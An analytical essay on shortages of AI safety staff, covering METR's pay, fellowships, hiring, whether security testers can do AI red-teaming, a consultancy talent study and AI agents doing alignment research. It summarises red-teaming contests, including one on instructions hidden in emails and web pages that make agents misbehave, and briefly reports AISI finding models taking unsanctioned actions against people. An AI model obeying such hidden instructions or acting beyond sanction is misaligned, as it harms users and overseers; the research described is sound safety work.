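Money affects the result only indirectly. An organisation can use it to recruit senior researchers from elsewhere, or to hire research managers so that each senior researcher can take on more juniors. Good research managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, which ought to widen the pool, but they do have to recognise bad research. METR asks for someone who can judge researchers' work across a range of problems and catch things going wrong early in its advert for such a post, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The salary is $250,000 to $450,000, and METR says it might pay an exceptional researcher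 much more.

### METR, with money to spend

METR's hiring is a partial test of whether pay can solve the shortage. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that AI safety research lacked people more than money. A Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), puts METR's staff at 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000. Barnes said METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to pay for it. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the lack of people limited the number of questions METR could study, particularly about how models reason internally. METR's president, Chris Painter, said in *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, that METR was turning down opportunities because it lacked the staff.

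METR's finances support the claim about money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to a CNBC report summarised by the jobs site Simplify. If each employee costs $500,000 a year including benefits, which is a guess, 35 people cost $17.5 million a year, and $71 million would pay for them for about four years. METR could evidently afford to hire more people, unless donors have spread their commitments over many years or METR needs most of the money for experiments.

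Other evaluators may be less financially secure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs and the pace of AI development are straining the people who test new models. METR takes no money from the leading AI companies or their staff, but it accepts free computing from the companies, which removes part of that cost.

METR has also raised its pay. One of its older research adverts offers $158,000 to $276,000. The advert probably dates from late 2023, because METR describes Anthropic's first safety policy in it as recent. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted in March, offers $285,548 to $503,116, which is about 80 percent more at both ends of the range. By comparison, median pay for American information security analysts rose 27 percent in six years.

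Blank and Stigler would expect pay to rise quickly in a shortage, but this comparison rests on two adverts from one employer, and the newer post may require more experience. Competition from AI companies could also explain part of the rise.

The 2026 advert was still online in June, three months after it went up, but one advert can cover several hires, so this doesn't prove that METR failed to fill it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for a series of appointments, including researchers from top PhD programmes, contractors who became full-time staff, and an experienced chief operating officer.

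This seems to conflict with the claim that METR can't find people, but an organisation may hire several good people in four months and still want many times more. The two statements may also reflect their audiences, since the progress report showed donors what their money had achieved and a newspaper interview can attract applicants. Neither includes the most useful figure for judging a labour shortage, which is how many posts METR would fill today if suitable people accepted its current offer.

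METR's pay also falls short of what AI companies offer. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but Painter acknowledged that METR can't offer shares. Suppose a company offers a researcher a salary of $450,000 and shares worth $500,000 a year. METR could match the salary and still offer less than half the total. To make up the difference in cash for that recruit and its 35 existing staff, METR would need another $18 million a year. The claim that people are scarcer than money therefore partly means that they are scarce at the pay METR has chosen.

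Painter also thought that more company staff might join METR if governments set up a clear system of regulation. If he is right, qualified people exist and some would accept lower total pay under such a system. It is unclear how many of its staff METR has hired from other safety organisations. One employee wrote that only two or three had held full-time technical AI safety jobs before joining. Another commenter disputed this, saying they recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for years.

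METR's highest-paid vacancy may be for a specialist in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins and other incidents, rather than for an alignment researcher. In September 2026 it was advertising the cyberforensics post at $402,048 to $578,583. The bottom of this range is about 40 percent above the bottom of the range for the research post. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, quotes the advert to mock it and doubts that METR understands the job it is describing.

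In September 2026, staff at AISI, the British government's institute, also said hiring was their bottleneck. This may only reflect limits on government pay, as with the US agencies that ran short of economists. AISI's difficulty would be stronger evidence of a general shortage if it persisted when the institute matched the pay at non-profits such as METR.

New laws could soon raise demand further. A bill in Massachusetts would require annual audits of AI companies by outside organisations, and independent assessments of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many people realise. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for these audits, called the work "a really intensive ask" but didn't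 think it insurmountable. Two members of Congress are drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until outside organisations have grown.

### Thousands of fellows and unfilled posts

Employers' complaints are hard to reconcile with the number of people trying to enter the field. A May 2026 review of published hiring evidence found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete fellowships in 2026. Yet many fellowships leave places unfilled, and senior posts stay open for months.

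When people apply to several fellowships, a low acceptance rate at each one makes getting a place look harder than it is. Suppose 5,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 100 places. Each fellowship accepts 2 percent of its applicants, but there are 1,000 places in total, so if nobody takes two, one applicant in five gets a place.

If 80 percent of the 2026 fellows stayed in the field, as MATS reports for its earlier participants, they would add between 1,600 and 2,000 people to a field that McAleese put at 1,100 FTEs a year earlier. Employers are almost certainly not hiring on that scale. Some fellowships are short or remote, some people complete more than one, and MATS fellows probably find jobs more easily than most because the program is prestigious. The share of all fellows who find lasting work in AI safety is likely to be well below 80 percent, but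 nobody has good figures.

The review should be read with some caution because its writer had been in the field for four months and the acceptance rates came from research not yet published. It also relied heavily on MATS for its account of technical hiring, so its agreement that senior researchers are scarce is not independent confirmation.

A shortage of senior staff explains much of the contradiction. In the supervision example, each senior trains two juniors every three years. Even if the field had 500 seniors, nearly half its estimated workforce, it could take on only about 333 new juniors a year. The expected number of fellows is at least six times that. Such a shortage would produce both large numbers of capable juniors and months-long searches for research leads.

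A shortage of mentors explains the empty fellowship places less well. If mentors were the only thing missing, programmes would have too few places, and strong applicants would fill them all. Programmes may be counting places for which they have desks and funding but no mentor time. Otherwise, they must be rejecting applicants they consider unsuitable, perhaps wrongly.

### Are employers rejecting people they need?

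Employers have little time to assess each applicant. One organisation reported 670 applications for one job managing special projects. Estimates of how long recruiters spend on each candidate at the first stage range from 30 seconds to about five minutes. Some applicants now use AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the advert that they can't discuss the experience listed when a recruiter calls. Work tests are more informative than CVs, but even good selection methods predict performance only moderately well.

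Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would be excellent. A hiring test passes 70 percent of them, but also 5 percent of everyone else. About 83 people pass, and only 35 of them are excellent. An employer that hires at random from this group will be disappointed more often than not and may decide that good people are rare. It has also rejected 15 excellent applicants, and will reject more if it responds by making the test harder.

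Employers' reports are consistent with this. One employer found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Another said that each hiring round produced at least 20 people who looked immediately qualified. These are anecdotes, and looking qualified is a low standard, but they don't suggest that employers can reliably identify the best applicants.

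Employers may also set their bar too high on purpose. Some say they would rather leave a post empty than fill it with the wrong person. How sensible this is depends on how the harm done by a bad hire compares with the benefit of a good one. If the two are equal, an employer should hire anyone who has a better than even chance of working out. If the harm is three times the benefit, the employer should require a chance above 75 percent. Nobody has published figures for the harm or the benefit in AI safety.

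The scarcity of supervision that MATS describes gives employers a reason to be strict about whom they hire, because a weak recruit takes senior researchers' time away from a stronger one. This reason applies mainly to recruits who need a lot of supervision. It applies less to experienced managers and administrators, who should need much less and might take work off the senior researchers.

Interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field suggest that such people struggle too. They had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government and operations. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a post managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the 18 eventually could no longer sustain the effort.

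Part of the difficulty was that employers didn't know how to interpret their experience. The same project included interviews with seven people who run organisations or help them recruit. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test a candidate's values but instead tested knowledge of the community, such as which events the candidate had attended and which terms they used. Separately, a public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience said they had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

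Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about problems in AI safety hiring, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. Few of the 18 appear to have been machine-learning researchers, so their experiences are weak evidence about whether the field is turning away people who could lead alignment research. They are better evidence about management and operations, where a shortage of research expertise is a less convincing reason for leaving a post empty.

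In 2024 MATS thought that people with Amplifier skills were in good supply outside AI safety, and found that organisations often hired them successfully with little previous exposure to the field. Hiring a capable manager can give senior researchers more time to supervise. If employers now reject such people for not knowing the right vocabulary, they are worsening their own shortage of supervision.

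## Whether security staff can do AI red-teaming

Cybersecurity workers, like experienced managers, might help ease the shortage. They outnumber people in AI safety by thousands to one, so even a tiny share of them could make a difference. How many could do AI red-teaming depends on how much of that job is security work, and people who run red teams disagree about this.

### The argument for a single profession

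In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Several of them work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the US Department of Defense funds.

They argue that somebody has to test the complete AI product, because an attacker will go for whichever part is weakest. A customer-service chatbot, for example, is a language model connected to databases, payment systems and web pages. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, isn't imitating a real attacker. It can also miss vulnerabilities that appear only when secure parts are combined.

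Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI teams attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning for or exploiting weaknesses in ordinary software, and none of the cyber teams reported attacking an AI component. But published papers may misrepresent daily practice. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) reports that Google's traditional red team may break into an internal system so that the AI red team can attack from there.

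Security staff would bring established practices such as threat modelling, which means writing down who might attack, what they want and what they can do, then testing the routes they would probably take. AI red-teamers often skip this step. Critics of jailbreak research, for instance, complain that researchers ignore whether an attacker could get the same information from a web search.

Security teams also agree rules of engagement with the organisation they test. These set out what testers may and may not attack, and who will publish the results and when. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that Google's testers may never touch real customer data and must log everything they do. Defenders can use the logs to tell the exercise from a real attack and to check afterwards what they missed. Outside testers of AI models often lack such an agreement, and the usage policies of leading AI companies often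 give them no legal protection even when they act in good faith.

The third practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness tells everyone who needs to fix it before making it public. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* gives an example of what can happen without it. Researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness.

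All three are ways of organising a test and acting on its results. An experienced security tester could introduce them to an AI red team almost at once, without knowing much about language models.

### What a security tester would have to learn

Attacks on AI are less repeatable than conventional exploits. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare them to social engineering, the security term for tricking people. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises outside security testing, told CSO Online (*AI red teaming comes of age*, 2026) that the same attack might work once or 90 times in 100 attempts.

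Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that a tester sees it succeed at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack has a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and reaching 95 percent takes 299 attempts. Someone who tries an exploit once and moves on would miss this weakness 99 times out of 100. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of almost 3 percent, which matters if millions of people use the product.

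Programmers can fix most software flaws by changing a little code, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that slightly altered images can fool image classifiers, and have made little progress in preventing it. Sinha and colleagues point out that security staff have some experience with flaws that have no known fix. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block particular attacks and add other layers of defence.

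Experience with one kind of AI doesn't always carry over to the next. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI red team in 2018 or 2019 (he has given both dates). He wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that when the team got early access to GPT-4 in 2022, the team's tools, list of known failures and procedures all stopped working. Its members had to start again, even though they already specialised in attacking AI. They retrained, and by about 2025 they had tested more than 100 generative AI applications.

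Fabian, who directs red-teaming at Google, thinks most red teams can already think like an attacker, which he considers the most important asset, and that many attacks don't require a doctorate. Training is also becoming easier to find. The security training company SANS, for example, now offers *SEC536*, a course on penetration testing of AI systems. Security teams do seem to feel they need such skills. AISec Engineer, an anonymous careers site, cites unnamed industry surveys in which 41 percent of security teams called AI their top skill need for 2026. The figure is hard to trace, and "AI skills" could mean using AI tools rather than attacking AI systems.

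### Harms with no attacker

Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers without being attacked. A customer relied on the policy, and the airline ended up in court. Siva Kumar gives another example, in which someone distressed by the loss of a pet turns to an AI assistant and gets a reply that makes things worse. A security tester could ask the assistant about a dead pet, but might not recognise a harmful answer.

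Siva Kumar says that Microsoft's team includes experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, and that its members together speak 17 languages fluently. In a 2026 interview with CSO Online, he also mentioned a linguist. The team still imitates spies and criminals, but also what he calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". He doesn't say in either account how many people do each job, so most of the team could be security engineers.

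*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts to help identify new risks. Even a company of Microsoft's size apparently wants more kinds of expertise than it has on staff.

CSET notes that a company chooses its red team according to the harms it expects, so the team may never look for others. The testers may also lack the right expertise, or have little in common with the ordinary users or skilled criminals they are supposed to represent. A team of only security staff would probably be good at finding security flaws but miss many other problems.

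The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* concludes that red-teaming as security professionals understand it is inadequate for AI. Sinha and colleagues partly agree, since they advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about harm to users, and chemists or virologists about weapons. But they treat these experts as consultants to a security team, which works best if the team knows when to call them, because someone who doesn't notice that a conversation has become manipulative won't ask a psychologist about it.

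Security staff are the subject experts in red-teaming for cyber misuse. The same code may protect a network or break into one, so judging whether an AI system has given dangerous help takes experience. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's answer and counting refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They also want cyber experts to judge what an AI coding agent has built. Their employer, Scale AI, has a commercial interest in such testing, but it is hard to see who other than cyber experts could make that judgement.

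Like security staff, current AI red-teamers often lack expertise outside computing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries, all with a background in computer science. Fourteen said they had expertise in language models, and seven said they focused on safety or security. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about company teams. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers 17 people in China, including product managers, outsourced testers and engineers who did some red-teaming as part of another job. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red-teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of language, culture, law or ethics. If a security tester knows little about psychology, it therefore makes sense to add a psychologist to the team rather than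 choose a machine-learning engineer who knows no more about it.

### What AI employers advertise for

AI companies want security staff. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 645 of them. The board tags each advert with the main skills it requires, and one advert can have several tags.

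| Skills tagged in AI companies' adverts | Share of the 645 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 49% | 314 |
| Security together with software engineering | 20% | 129 |
| Security together with research | 8% | 52 |
| Software engineering | 39% | 253 |
| Research | 37% | 239 |
| Research together with software engineering | 17% | 111 |

Nearly half of the adverts asked for security skills, but this doesn't mean half of the jobs were in red-teaming. AI companies have to protect their models, data and networks from theft, and ordinary security engineers do much of that work. Only about one in six of the security adverts also had the research tag. The board's staff also choose which jobs to list, and may favour security posts at AI companies over, say, sales posts.

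A small specialist job site shows a similar pattern. One of its pages, *AI Security Research*, listed 75 openings for security engineering at AI companies and 20 for AI red-teaming and offensive security. If AI companies hire many more people to defend their systems than to test their models, the two kinds of work compete for the same recruits.

It is less clear how much experience AI red-teaming jobs require. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most AI-related postings on its job board were for people with one to nine years' experience, though employers often said they would love to hire more senior people. Those postings cover all AI roles, and red-teaming jobs could easily require more experience.

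Pay is hard to compare because there is no official American figure for penetration testers alone. The closest is the median for information security analysts, which was $124,910 in May 2024. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for an AI security researcher at $214,000 to $280,000 in San Francisco, or £144,000 to £189,000 in London. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, according to *AI Security Research*. Apollo's San Francisco range starts about 70 percent above the analysts' median, and OpenAI's starts at more than double it.

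Some security staff could probably earn more by moving into AI, but two adverts can't show that AI red-teaming generally pays better than penetration testing. San Francisco salaries are high, and a skilled penetration tester would expect more than the median analyst earns. Both adverts are also for researchers, and red-teaming can be much more casual work. Effective Altruism's job board also listed a part-time, remote job checking AI systems for security weaknesses, with no pay stated.

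It is also unclear how many penetration testers are looking for a new job. Some might be, since CyberSN's count of job adverts for them fell by nearly half in a year. But Tech Newsday's *AI boom is driving a surge in cybersecurity jobs* reports that listings for cybersecurity advisers rose 11 percent in a year, partly because AI systems now find so many flaws in software.

### Who succeeds in contests

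Contests give some idea of how quickly people learn AI red-teaming. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 11 tasks that HackerOne and the hacking-practice site Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people or teams who registered, 217 solved at least one task. Of those 217, 158 solved their first task within an hour of starting, and the median time was about 19 minutes. The median number of tasks solved among the 217 was ten. Only 74 solved the final and hardest task, and 72 solved all 11.

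These figures somewhat overstate how well the entrants did, because the analysis counts participants as active only after a first success and so leaves out anyone who tried and failed. Bozdemir and colleagues don't report the entrants' occupations, though the organisers' usual customers suggest that many worked in security. The tasks also had definite answers, so nobody had to make judgements such as whether medical advice was dangerous.

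In larger contests the success rate per attempt was low. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. A later contest tested whether instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files could make AI agents misbehave without the user noticing. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The paper concludes that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

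If a few people find most of the weaknesses, retraining hundreds of average security testers would help less than one might expect from their number. RAND's researchers made a similar point about cybersecurity in 2014. But some people can find more weaknesses simply by making more attempts, even if they are no more skilled. If two entrants each succeed in 3 percent of their attempts, the one who makes 5,000 attempts will have about 150 successes and the one who makes 200 will have about six. Some attacks also worked in many scenarios, so an entrant with one good idea could record many successes.

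*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot exercise with the US standards agency NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The organisers then picked a team for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers, and say the team came from a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines. This suggests that people can do well without a security career, although the organisers had deliberately invited many professions and may have chosen the team for variety. The paper doesn't compare scores by background.

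If security staff in one AI red-teaming exercise outperformed psychologists in another, the wording of the instructions might explain the difference, so the two groups can't be compared this way. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, in which the testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals and security practitioners. They also ran 22,500 simulated attacks with an AI attacker, changing only the instructions. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and those with explicit definitions of harm with fewer.

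A fair comparison would give both groups the same model, instructions and hours, and have experts judge the findings without knowing who made them. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would find a particular serious weakness, a study would need about 97 testers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Contests already attract more people than that, so organisers could learn a good deal by asking entrants about their jobs, even though people choose whether to enter. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, hopes to improve the design of future contests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, and could add this question.

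### How soon security staff could help

Good penetration testers could probably be useful in attacking AI products within weeks. They already know how to plan a test and examine the software around a model, and the HackerOne contest suggests that the basic attacks take hours to learn. They could judge cyber misuse from the start. Learning to measure how often a model fails and to keep up as models change would probably take some months of practice alongside people who know the models well. These are estimates, since nobody seems to have tracked security staff as they moved into AI red-teaming.

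Demand for people to run routine attacks may also fall while security staff retrain. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer that succeeded more often than human contestants on one set of tests.

In tests for biological or psychological harm, more security staff would help only until the subject experts ran out of time. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 hours of attackers' time and 200 hours of biologists' time each month, and each test needs 100 hours from attackers and 40 from biologists. The attackers have time for ten tests but the biologists have time for only five, so doubling the number of attackers would not increase the number of tests. Retraining a security engineer as a virologist would take years, so it makes more sense to hire a virologist and teach them to test a chatbot.

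Alignment research would gain less from security recruits than red-teaming would, because few security jobs prepare people to work out why a model acts against its developers' wishes or how to train it differently. Recruits could help to contain and monitor models that might act this way, which Sinha and colleagues compare to defending against a disloyal employee. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues thought that such models posed very little risk, but that view is harder to defend after AISI found models taking unsanctioned actions against real people.

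Most security staff who moved into alignment would therefore start as junior researchers and need supervision from senior researchers, who are already too few to supervise this year's fellows. Security staff might do more for alignment by taking over security testing from researchers who now do it themselves. If a researcher spends one day a week on these tests, this would free that day for alignment research.

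## Work trials of outside specialists and AI systems

Most security staff would have to learn machine learning before they could do alignment research. IT consultancies, which build and run computer systems for other organisations, already employ some people who know it. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many such people they employ, and gave eight firms a piece of AI safety research to do. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the study and planned to fund two-month alignment projects at firms that did well.

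### Searching 3.27 million employees

The study measures potential supply, meaning people outside a field who could do its work now or after short training. Schons and colleagues set a fairly high technical standard. A qualified person had to be able to train a language model such as GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, work out why a training run went wrong, and follow research papers. That person didn't have to know anything about alignment or be able to choose a research problem.

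The team collected company names from the business database Crunchbase, from authors' affiliations on machine-learning papers, and from web searches and personal contacts. After removing duplicates, very small firms and very new ones, it screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine-learning consulting. The median firm had 28 employees. Together the firms had about 3.27 million, nearly all of them at 20 giant firms.

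Two reviewers read 585 CVs from LinkedIn and judged 153 of the people qualified. The team then looked for ways to reproduce these judgements automatically. It used keyword filters that favoured phrases such as "research scientist" and "interpretability" and rejected profiles containing words such as "certificate", "customer" or "leader". It also used three language models to accept or reject about 250,000 profiles.

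The final estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. That is about one employee in 2,900, but nearly twice the 604 technical FTEs that McAleese counted in AI safety.

### Why a good test fails on a rare group

Schons and colleagues' combined method recognised 79 percent of the qualified people among the 585 (its sensitivity) and rejected 92.6 percent of the rest (its specificity). About a quarter of the group was qualified, so most of the people it accepted were qualified. With the same accuracy, simply counting everyone the method accepted among 3.27 million consultants would be nearly useless.

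Suppose 1,121 of the consultants are qualified. The method would accept 0.79 × 1,121, or about 886 of them. It would also accept 7.4 percent of the 3,267,879 others, or about 242,000 people. Only one accepted person in 274 would be qualified. In general, if p is the share of people who are qualified, the share of accepted people who are qualified is

0.79p / (0.79p + 0.074(1 − p))

For even half of the people it accepts to be qualified, the method would have to reject 99.97 percent of unqualified people. The team had only 432 unqualified CVs to test it on, too few to distinguish 99.97 percent from 99.5 percent. An error of one percentage point in that rejection rate would change the count by about 33,000 people, roughly 30 times the final estimate.

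Schons and colleagues therefore started with an assumption about how common qualified people are in firms of each size, then used the CVs to update it. The table shows the effect in a simplified version that treats the combined method as one test.

| Employees in the firm | Assumed share qualified | Chance that an accepted person is qualified | Chance that a rejected person is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
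| Under 100 | 10% | 54% | 2.4% |
| 100 to 999 | 5% | 36% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.1% | 1% | 0.02% |

An accepted CV counts as about a hundredth of a qualified person if it comes from a giant firm, but as more than half if the same CV comes from a firm of 50 people. This weighting keeps false positives from dominating the total.

The actual model uses the verdicts of three keyword filters and three language models, so someone accepted by all six gets a much higher probability of being qualified than someone accepted by only one. It also allows for shared mistakes. Of the 432 unqualified people, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly accepted 11, GPT-5 mini 57 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74. If these mistakes were unrelated, all three language models would wrongly accept about 140 people out of 250,000. If the other two also accepted everyone Claude wrongly accepted, the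 number would be about 6,400. The team estimated the overlap in mistakes from the 585 CVs, then reran the whole calculation 1,000 times with resampled data to get its interval.

The assumed shares were guesses, but they did not alone determine the result. The final estimate was 2.6 percent of staff for small firms, against an assumed 10 percent, and 1.7 percent for medium-sized firms, against an assumed 5 percent. The estimates for the giant firms are the weakest. Language models had processed few of their CVs, so for most of these firms the team had only the number of profiles matching each keyword filter. The team generated artificial employee records to fit those numbers, ran them through the model, and halved the result because this procedure had given overestimates for firms where real CVs were also available. The 20 giants contribute 401 people to the total, with an interval from 57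 to 1,474.

The method may also be less accurate than the figures of 79 and 92.6 percent indicate. The team chose its keywords using 421 of the 585 CVs and then tested them on all 585. It had also included people from AI companies and alignment organisations to have enough positive examples. A language model may identify a researcher at OpenAI more easily than an equally good one at a consultancy whose profile describes client projects.

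### Nine researchers at Anthropic

Schons and colleagues also tried the method on well-known AI companies. They estimated that 9 of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were qualified, with an interval from 1 to 26. Anthropic trains some of the most capable language models in the world, and McAleese had counted 40 people working on technical safety alone there. Using the same method, Schons and colleagues found nobody qualified at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company with 67 staff, or at Mila, a large academic AI institute in Quebec.

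The team called the Anthropic figure implausible and blamed the lack of CVs read by language models and starting assumptions meant for consultancies. Missing CVs can't be the whole explanation, because language models did read profiles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the estimates were still only 96 of 6,500 staff at OpenAI and 237 of 6,500 at Google DeepMind. The three language models had each accepted between 397 and 845 people at OpenAI.

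The starting assumption probably caused more of the error. The team assumed that 1 percent of staff at a firm of that size were qualified, which gives an accepted person about a 10 percent chance of being qualified. If it had assumed 30 percent for an AI company, that chance would have been about 82 percent. The error matters less for ordinary consultancies, for which the team chose its assumptions, but it could lead the team to miss a large firm or division with an unusual concentration of researchers.

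The total is too high as a measure of people for hire because the 403 "consultancies" include the AI companies Cohere and Mistral AI, the data company Scale AI, the chip maker Cerebras and the Russian technology company Yandex. These five account for about 213 of the 1,121 people, and few of their researchers are likely to be available for contract work on alignment. Cohere and Mistral also appear in the study's comparison group of AI companies.

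### Eight firms and a three-day task

The CVs can't show whether consultants can do safety research, so the team also tested some firms in a work trial. It approached 97 firms, 57 of which were not among the 403. Twenty applied. Some withdrew, the team turned others down, and the remaining eight took the trial in July and August 2025. Each supplied the equivalent of two full-time people for three days.

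The task was "unlearning", or training a model to lose particular knowledge, for instance about weapons. The firms had to write a version that removed the knowledge in stages, build it into existing research code, and check whether further training brought the knowledge back. Two machine-learning researchers scored each submission. Technical correctness counted for 40 percent, experimental rigour for 25 percent, and code quality and communication for 15 percent each. Extras could add up to ten points.

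Three firms scored above 90 percent and received a recommendation for technical AI safety work. Two scored between 50 and 70 percent and received a conditional recommendation. The other three scored below 50 percent. Some consultants can clearly do this work well, but five recommendations in eight trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 24 to 91 percent. The firms had also volunteered, passed an interview and presumably sent some of their best people. No alignment researchers did the same task, so nobody knows what an ordinary team at AISI or METR would have scored.

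Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, apart from two firms that worked for free. Over a 2,000-hour year that is $90,000 to $700,000 per person, the top of which is well above METR's highest advertised research salary of $503,116. But a client doesn't have to keep a consultancy on after the project ends, which is useful to an organisation with uncertain funding.

Schons and colleagues found that even very competent consultancies wanted a "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the results of the research and take responsibility for its direction. Hiring a consultancy therefore uses some of the scarcest expertise, though perhaps less than hiring juniors would, because a consultancy brings its own managers and staff who know how to run a project. Small firms said they lacked capacity, while large ones had minimum contract sizes. If a tenth of the 1,121 people could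 be freed for alignment work, the field would gain about 112 people, or between 25 and 317 across the study's interval.

Many experts in machine learning know little about alignment. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts least worried about AI were also the least familiar with such concepts.

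The survey is small, and an expert may know the idea without knowing the term. An intelligent newcomer could also learn the term in an afternoon, but would need much longer to learn which experiments have failed and why, or when a model's good behaviour proves little. The survey is therefore better evidence that outsiders need an introduction to alignment than that they couldn't contribute to it.

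A METR staff member had AI agents attempt the same unlearning task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made eight attempts each and scored between 30 and 40 percent. In most attempts the agents produced usable settings and a coherent write-up, but they completed any unlearning in only a few, and they never checked whether the knowledge came back. Both models are from the summer of 2025 and are now badly out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models, and AI has since improved most on this kind of work, a three-day programming task with written instructions.

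### Automated researchers against 28 human ones

In a more recent experiment, AI agents did alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to train a small language model, and tried them out. One attempt used about half an hour of training on a single graphics processor. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

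Each problem had three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The researchers measured how much of the remaining room for improvement a method used up:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model gave honest answers 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across benchmarks. Closing 50 percent of the gap on each of three benchmarks scored 0.5, but closing 90 percent on two and nothing on the third scored zero.

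To guard against false success, Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and hid one benchmark per problem from the agents. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that the researchers selected for further tests kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

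For the human comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They produced 30 ideas covering seven problems. The team implemented each idea and used it to train the model three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities.

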